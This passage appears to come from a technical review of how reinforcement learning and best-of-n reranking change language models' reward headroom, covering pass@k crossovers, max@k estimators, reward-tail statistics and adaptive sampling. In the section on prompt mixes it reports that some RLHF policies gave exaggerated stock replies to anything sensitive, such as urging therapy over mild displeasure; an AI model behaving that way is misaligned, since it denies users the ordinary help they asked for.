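One objection is that, with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, which inflates the starting model's score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training makes correct reasoning more likely even where pass@n shows no gain. A stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), CoT-pass@k often shows larger gains from training that rewards the reasoning process.

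Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The samples are small, but they show no sign that guessing favoured the starting model. Guessing also can't easily explain the same pattern in code, where a program has to pass every test.

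*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, September 2026) poses a stronger challenge. Yang points out that neighbouring points on a pass@n curve reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead puts a confidence band around the whole difference between the curves, and counts a crossing only if the band lies above zero at some small n and below zero at a larger one.

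Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, and that one failed after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four from Yue and colleagues' study, all four of which had appeared to cross.

The token limit can create or hide a crossing. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, its starting model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so the short limit exaggerated the benefit of training.

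Yang then compared four trained models with their starting models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt (points) | Lead at 128 attempts (points) | Clear crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

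Crossings occur, but they are smaller and less general than the 2025 curves suggested. Yang also trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and remained behind at 4,096, while a version trained on supervised examples stayed ahead throughout.

ProRL is also a main piece of evidence for the opposing view. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites a report by ProRL's developers that long training produced solutions the starting model couldn't reach by sampling. Both findings can be true because pass@n is an average over problems, and a model can become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others.

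### How training loses a solution

Two AIME problems in Yang's data show such a split. ProRL's starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL succeeded in 105 attempts on one problem and in none on the other. Training improved the average success rate on hard problems, and the loss at large n came from the 2–3% of problems where the success rate fell to zero.

On those problems, the trained model usually finished its answer normally but repeatedly gave the same wrong result, often the starting model's most common mistake. Yang gave the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. Most of the problems stayed unsolved, which suggests that searching over partial answers would often fail on them too.

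Exact optimisation would not cause this loss. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of a right answer rise on every problem the policy can sometimes solve, so best-of-n success rises at every n. A fall on the training problems therefore means that the policy has not reached this optimum, even though its headroom has shrunk. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 on their training problems fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

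A likely reason is that the policy uses the same parameters for every problem. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models a policy as a mixture of solution strategies shared across problems. Suppose strategy A solves 70% of the problems, strategy B solves only the other 30%, and the policy uses each half the time. A single attempt succeeds 50% of the time, and 64 attempts solve almost all the problems. If training raises the use of A to 99.9%, a single attempt succeeds 70% of the time, but 64 attempts solve only about 72% of the problems.

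Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any update that raises average success must lower success on at least one problem. This loss does not always produce a crossing, which depends on whether the loss affects the hardest problems. The theorem does not apply if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Liu's model also fixes in advance what each strategy can solve, so it excludes the possibility that training teaches the policy a better strategy.

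Rare solutions are also hard to reinforce. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight then get the same reward, so they give GRPO no learning signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this missing signal as the obstacle to solving new problems and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome it.

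### Training for the best of k answers

Another remedy is to change the training objective from the expected reward of one answer to max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers, which is what a user who reranks receives. With right-or-wrong rewards, maximising max@k is the same as maximising pass@k.

The gradient estimate uses the same idea as the estimator for H_n. Given n sampled answers to a problem, each answer gets credit from every subset of size k that contains it, equal to the highest reward in that subset. Training then adjusts each answer's log-probability in proportion to its total credit. As before, the estimate is unbiased. It also doesn't require listing the subsets, because with the rewards sorted from lowest to highest, answer i is the best in C(i−1, k−1) subsets, and each higher answer j is the best in C(j−2, k−2) of the subsets that contain i.

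Walder and Karkhanis derived this estimator for both right-or-wrong and graded rewards in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). The table applies it with k = 2 to the four answers from the earlier worked example, after dividing each total by the number of pairs that contain the answer.

| Reward | Ordinary credit, minus mean | Average best reward in its pairs | max@2 credit, minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
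| 0.2 | −0.80 | 1.27 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 1.27 | −0.15 |
| 1.1 | +0.10 | 1.33 | −0.08 |
| 1.8 | +0.80 | 1.80 | +0.38 |

Ordinary training reinforces the answer with reward 1.1 because it is above average. Max@2 training lowers its probability because it adds little when a better answer is available. The two lowest answers get equal credit because neither can beat the other two, so max@2 training adds no extra penalty for a very bad answer.

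Before the mean is subtracted, even the worst answer gets positive credit. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that the original estimator can therefore push the policy towards some incorrect answers in a batch, although its steps are right on average. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that such credits can be too high and proposes a version with an average of zero.

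*The Best of N Worlds* adapts the estimator to training that updates the policy several times on one batch. By the later updates, the policy has changed slightly since it generated the answers. An exact correction would multiply probability ratios within every subset, which takes too much computation. The researchers instead use an approximation that works when the ratios are close to 1, so the corrected estimate is only approximately unbiased.

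The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning that also makes three updates per batch.

| Policy | CodeContests, one sample | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary RL, one pass | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary RL, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
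| max@k, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

On CodeContests, the policy trained with max@k beat the starting model at every sample budget measured, though its lead had shrunk to 0.003 by n = 256. Compared with a policy given one pass of ordinary training, it scored 0.017 higher at n = 128 but 0.031 lower on single answers. Its headroom was also larger, at 0.348 against 0.300, even though it was the better policy when drawing 128 answers.

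The case for the new objective is weaker on LiveCodeBench, where four passes of ordinary training did better with both one sample and 128. The paper's main comparison, in which max@k beats its closest rival by up to 3.7 points, leaves out ordinary training.

The details of the estimator also matter. A version of Walder and Karkhanis's method that doesn't correct for outdated answers reached only 0.647 at n = 128 on CodeContests, well below the score from ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis themselves report that models trained with higher k solve more and harder problems, and that annealing k during training improves both pass@1 and pass@k.

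### Reranking mathematics with a learned model

All these best-of-n figures assume that a checker picks the best sample. A programmer may have tests to run, but someone with a new mathematics problem has no answer key and needs a learned model to choose. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. To label the training data, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as good if at least one attempt reached the known answer.

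They used this kind of reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, then to choose from 256 solutions the one whose lowest-scoring step scored highest. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

| Problems and policy | One answer | Best of 256 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before PPO | 77.9% | 87.1% | 9.2 |
| GSM8K, after PPO | 84.1% | 88.4% | 4.3 |
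| MATH, before PPO | 28.6% | 37.3% | 8.7 |
| MATH, after PPO | 33.0% | 41.1% | 8.1 |

Reranking still helped on both sets after training, although the gain on GSM8K halved. These gains only approximate the headroom, because the single answers were generated by always choosing the most probable token, and the reranked figures for MATH, a harder set of competition problems, cover only 500 of the test problems. The higher accuracies in the paper's abstract, 89.1% and 43.5%, come from combining the reward model with a majority vote.

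Comparing reranking with majority voting also suggests why reranking gained no more. On MATH before PPO, reranking with the reward model reached 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a plain majority vote. After PPO, the vote was more accurate, at 42.3% compared with 41.1%. Training had therefore improved the pool of solutions by more than the reranked accuracy showed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model could no longer judge the stronger policy well enough. They don't report pass@256, which would show how often the reward model overlooked a correct solution.

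## How the sample budget and the choice of prompts change the answer

Glaese and colleagues reranked 8 answers for Sparrow, Nakano and colleagues reranked 64 for WebGPT, and the *Math-Shepherd* experiments used 256. Their gains aren't directly comparable because H_n rises with n, at a rate that depends on the reward distribution. The curve flattens even when much higher rewards exist, so it can't show the total reward available. H_n also depends on the prompts, and it is hardest to measure on prompts unlike any used in training.

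### How fast the best reward grows

The table gives H_n for three reward distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The bounded distribution is uniform, so every reward between a floor and a ceiling is equally likely.

| Samples | Bounded | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 3.74 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 |
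| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 |

For the bounded distribution, H_n is √12 × [n/(n+1) − 1/2], which approaches a ceiling of 1.73. For the exponential distribution, it is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like log n, so each fourfold increase in samples adds about 1.4. The Gaussian has no simple formula. Its H_n grows roughly like √(2 log n), but this approximation is too high at practical sample sizes. At n = 64, it gives 2.88, while the actual value is 2.34.

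With four samples, the three distributions give almost the same headroom, but with 1,000 the exponential distribution gives nearly four times as much as the bounded one. The choice of n can therefore reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose policy A has bounded rewards with a standard deviation of 1.2, and policy B has exponential rewards with a standard deviation of 1. A has more headroom at n = 4 (1.25 against 1.08), but B has nearly twice as much as A at n = 64 (3.74 against 2.01).

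### Why a flattening curve doesn't show the highest reward

Take n + 1 answers and remove one at random. The best reward changes only if the removed answer was the best, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1), and it then drops to the second-best reward. So

H_{n+1} − H_n = (average gap between the best and second-best of n + 1 answers) / (n + 1).

Going from n to n + 1 samples raises the expected best reward by the average gap between the top two of the n + 1 samples, divided by n + 1. This division flattens the curve for almost any distribution, so a flat curve doesn't show that rewards are near a ceiling. With exponential rewards of mean 1, the average gap is exactly 1 at every sample size, with no sign of a ceiling, yet going from 99 to 100 samples adds only 0.01. With Gaussian rewards, going from 100 to 200 samples adds about 0.24 standard deviations, and improving on the best of 100 by a full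 standard deviation takes about 2,600 samples.

The best reward can also level off as the number of samples grows, then rise steeply. Suppose one answer in 10,000 solves a problem properly and has a reward of 10, while the rewards of the rest are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 averages 2.58, barely above the 2.51 it would average without the rare answer, because nearly all sets of 100 samples miss that answer. The best of 10,000 averages about 7.7.

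Headroom at very large sample budgets provides little information about training. A language model gives every token some probability, so unless the sampling method excludes rare tokens, reranking an unlimited number of samples would eventually find the highest-scoring answer of the permitted length. That answer is the same for the reference policy and the trained policy, so in the limit their headrooms differ only because their mean rewards differ.

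### Noise in the estimate

When n = N, the estimate for each prompt is a single maximum, and its spread across repeated samples depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. With 64 draws and a reward standard deviation of 1, the maximum has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for bounded rewards, 0.45 for Gaussian rewards and 1.28 for exponential rewards. Drawing 256 answers and still estimating the best of 64 reduces the standard deviation for exponential rewards to about 0.60.

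If the goal is an average over prompts, new prompts often reduce the error more than extra answers to old ones. Suppose rewards are exponential and the true H_64 varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 25,600 answers in total, drawing 256 for each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 0.12, while drawing 64 for each of 400 prompts gives about 0.08. Studying individual prompts or higher values of n still requires more answers per prompt.

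A few prompts can also account for much of the average. If 95 prompts have a headroom of 0.5 and five have a headroom of 10, the mean is 0.98 and the five contribute about half of it. Another random set of 100 prompts could easily include two or eight such prompts, giving a mean of 0.69 or 1.26. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole prompts, and the median (0.5 here) is worth reporting alongside the mean.

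### What reward distributions look like in practice

Extrapolating beyond N requires an assumption about the upper tail of the reward distribution. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) tested several such assumptions using 960 scored answers per prompt, across 24 combinations of four instruction-tuned language models, three reward models and two sets of 100 prompts. Each method used a small batch of rewards to estimate how the batch's best answer ranked among all the answers the model might give. The paper then checked the estimates against 480 held-out answers.

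On average, a new answer beats the best of 15 with probability 1/16 and the best of 240 with probability 1/241. The predictions below cover four of the six methods that Jacobson and colleagues tested, and combine these exact values with the average errors they report.

| Method | Predicted chance of beating the best of 15 | Predicted chance of beating the best of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 6.3% | 0.4% |
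| Normal distribution | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Mixture of two normals | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Smoothed version of the sample | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Exponential fitted to e^reward, upper half only | 4.3% | 0.3% |

The normal distribution's prediction is nearly right for batches of 15 but more than four times too high for batches of 240. Extrapolating from its good fit at small n would therefore overestimate the headroom beyond the sample.

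*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that may explain part of this error. Its histograms of rewards for individual prompts often look roughly normal, but on some prompts most answers score high and a few score very low. The low scores increase the standard deviation without adding any high rewards, so a fitted normal distribution extends too far upward. *BEACON* reduces the effect by replacing extremely low rewards with the current estimate of the mean when it updates its model of the distribution.

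They also plot rewards separately for correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both distributions look roughly normal, and correct solutions have the higher mean. If very few of a prompt's solutions are correct, their rewards could therefore form a small second peak that a modest sample misses, as in the one-in-10,000 example.

Jacobson and colleagues found that the rewards they observed had a far lighter tail than an exponential. The exponential column is therefore a poor guide to their reward models, and the earlier example, in which perfect training doubled the headroom, seems less likely in practice. But with only 960 answers, they could learn little about answers rarer than one in 1,000. They also didn't measure the rewards used in training, because the reward models came from different developers than the language models.

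The scale of the rewards also differed greatly between reward models. Under ArmoRM, the typical standard deviation among answers to the same prompt was between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on the language model and the prompts. Under the other two, it was between 0.63 and 0.97. A headroom of 0.02 would therefore be at least two standard deviations under ArmoRM and negligible under the others. Jacobson and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each reward with its rank among the answers to the prompt, scaled from 0 to 1. That suits their purpose, but ranks, like win rates, don't measure how far apart the rewards are, so their results can't be converted into H_n.

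### How many samples before stopping?

Adaptive methods choose the sample budget separately for each prompt. If the reward distribution is known, the best rule is to stop once the expected improvement from one more answer is less than the penalty for drawing it. For Gaussian rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a penalty of 0.1 per answer, this means stopping at the first reward above 0.90. About 18% of answers exceed that threshold, so the method draws 5.4 answers on average, and the accepted answer has an average reward of 1.45. Always drawing 8 answers and keeping the best gives an average reward of 1.42. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 raises the adaptive method's average number of draws to about 9.5.

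BEACON applies the same idea when the distribution is unknown. It assumes that rewards are normally distributed, estimates their mean and spread from three answers, and updates the estimate after each further answer. It stops when the expected gain from another answer no longer justifies the penalty for drawing it, or after 32 answers. Wan and colleagues report these average numbers of answers with a penalty of 0.1 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

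| Language model | Mathematics problems | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The selected answers scored slightly below the best of 32. For Qwen on mathematics, the average standardised reward was 1.78, compared with 1.85.

The stopping point depends partly on the assumed penalty for sampling, so the policy may still be able to produce better responses after an early stop. In a separate analysis, raising this penalty from 0.01 to 0.50 reduced the average number of samples from 28.4 to 4.1 and accuracy from 54.2% to 47.8%.

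Low headroom can mean either that all the samples for a prompt scored high or that they all scored low. On about 20% of problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, BEACON stopped after the minimum of three samples because all the answers scored high. On about 25% of the problems from AIME 2024, a harder competition, it stopped early because all the answers scored low.

Wan and colleagues report that BEACON uses up to 80% fewer samples than a fixed budget, a much larger saving than Jacobson and colleagues found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Jacobson and colleagues require their adaptive method to match the average rank of best-of-n, whereas BEACON accepts a small loss of reward. Jacobson and colleagues' method draws one batch, then decides whether to draw a second and how large it should be. When waiting time was ignored, it used 10.1% fewer answers than best-of-40.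 With exact knowledge of each answer's rank it would have used 25.0% fewer, so uncertainty about the distribution eliminated more than half of the possible saving. They also derive an upper limit of about 49% on the saving for any method that matches the average rank of best-of-40, even one that knows the distribution and draws answers one at a time.

Samples from an adaptive method are poor for estimating H_n. The method tends to stop just after a high reward, which biases the sample average upward, and the subset estimator assumes the number of answers doesn't depend on their rewards. A study of headroom should therefore fix N in advance.

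### The equivalent budget

The sample budget can also measure how much training achieved. The equivalent budget is the n at which the best of n answers from the reference policy has the same average reward as one answer from the trained policy. It describes the diagonal comparison that Gao and colleagues use, and a developer can read it as the number of samples training saves per prompt.

The equivalent budget grows much faster than the reward. If rewards are Gaussian, training that raises the mean reward by one standard deviation has an equivalent budget of about 4 samples, a gain of two standard deviations about 27, and a gain of four about 18,000. A small error in the measured reward can therefore change the equivalent budget a lot, especially for a well-trained policy.

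If reranking gains follow the Gaussian curve, WebGPT's estimated gains of 0.32 from training and 0.75 from best-of-64 reranking imply an equivalent budget of about 4 samples. For the positive-sentiment policy that Liu and colleagues searched, the equivalent budget was above 50, because single answers from the trained policy succeeded more often than the best of 50 answers from the policy before PPO. Reranking the trained policy's answers still added 20 points, so a high equivalent budget doesn't show that little reward is left unclaimed.

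*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough estimate for a chat assistant. The researchers, at Anthropic, used models of up to 52 billion parameters. They started with a model that had learned to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt full of examples of a helpful assistant. They trained it with PPO, collected new human comparisons of the trained models' answers, and retrained the reward model and policy about once a week for five weeks.

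Bai and colleagues also reranked 1, 4, 16 or 64 answers from a model of the same type as the one RLHF started from. Crowdworkers rated the chosen answers as more helpful at each larger budget. Bai and colleagues judged that their final RLHF models performed about as well as best-of-64 or better, which suggests an equivalent budget of at least 64 answers.

The paper describes this comparison as holding only "very roughly and heuristically". The starting model and reward model used for reranking came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings. The final RLHF models benefited from a newer reward model and comparisons that included answers by trained policies. Part of their advantage may therefore come from a better reward model, which could also have improved the reranked answers. A fairer test would rerank 64 answers from the starting model with the final reward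 model and have the same crowdworkers compare them with the RLHF model's single answers.

The result still differs from WebGPT's, where people favoured the best of 64 answers from the cloned model. One possible reason is that Bai and colleagues restricted training much less, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 compared with WebGPT's 0.02. They say the KL penalty probably had very little effect during most of training. They also kept updating the reward model as the policy changed. They did not report reranking the final RLHF models' answers, so those models' headroom is unknown.

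### Different prompts, different headroom

An average H_n also depends on the mix of prompts. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues tracked one policy's reward separately on requests for help and on attempts to provoke harmful answers. Its scores reached the upper end of those in the human comparison data on the harmful requests but stayed well within the usual range on the requests for help. The researchers concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and probably not far enough on helpfulness. Many policies from that stage gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed mild displeasure.

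Headroom was not measured separately on harmful requests and requests for help, but it could easily differ between them. Stock refusals leave little variation to rerank, whereas answers to an open-ended request can differ in many ways. If H_16 were 0.2 on harmful requests and 1.5 on requests for help, the same policy would average 0.85 on an even mix and 1.24 on a mix with 80% requests for help.

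Testing the policy on new prompts from the same source checks whether it has merely learned good answers to its training prompts. Llama 2's reward curves cover only training prompts, so they can't rule this out. The prompts should also be new to the reward model. Bai and colleagues trained both the policy and the reward model on 137,000 prompts from the reward model's comparison data. A language model wrote the policy's other 369,000 training prompts.

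Even held-out prompts can differ from actual use. For their held-out tests, Bai and colleagues had the policy write one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had already written. When crowdworkers talked to the trained models, the prompt included the models' own earlier replies. The reward model's scores on held-out prompts predicted a much larger improvement than crowdworkers reported. Scoring the live conversations instead removed a significant part of the gap, so the change of context had altered the average reward and may have altered the headroom too.

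Neither kind of prompt tests whether the policy follows its reward model in unfamiliar situations, such as a new language or a much longer task. Bai et al., Wan et al. and Jacobson et al. report no headroom measurements for such a test. The test would require the two-by-two comparison on all three kinds of prompt, with the same reward model, temperature and sample budget. The table shows one possible result, using invented rewards, with the reward for the reference policy's single answers set to zero for each kind of prompt.

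| Prompts | Reference, best of 16 | Trained, one sample | Trained, best of 16 | Trained policy's H_16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Held out, same source | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

This policy does nearly as well on held-out prompts as on its training prompts, so what it learned generalizes beyond the training set. On unfamiliar prompts it still produces high-scoring answers, but hardly more often than the reference policy does. If its single-answer reward were also 0.3 but its H_16 were only 0.1, it would more likely be giving a stock reply. The reference policy's scores matter because some prompts produce a wider range of rewards regardless of training.

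The reward model may also be less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. In the independent Gaussian model used earlier, let true quality have a standard deviation of 1 on all prompts. If the standard deviation of the reward model's error rises from 0.5 on familiar prompts to 1.5 on unfamiliar ones, H_16 rises from 1.97 to 3.18, but the real gain from reranking falls from 1.58 to 0.98. The higher headroom would look like a failure to generalise even if the policy's answers were just as good on the unfamiliar prompts.

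A reward model can badly misjudge an unusual answer. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a reward model scored a confident but subtly wrong explanation of how US presidential elections work far above an answer that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written both answers, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the model made this error because its training comparisons contained only answers written by language models.

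Such errors don't matter if the question is whether the policy pursues its reward model's score in new situations, because the score is then the right measure, errors included. High headroom on unfamiliar prompts would mean that the policy doesn't fully pursue the score. This could be a good outcome, since the policy may have learned what people wanted on the training prompts and kept doing it where the reward model scores answers inaccurately. To test this, people would have to compare the policy's ordinary answers with the reranked ones on the same unfamiliar prompts. If they prefer the reranked answers, the policy has failed to carry over something useful from training, but if they prefer the ordinary ones, it has generalised better than the reward model that trained it.
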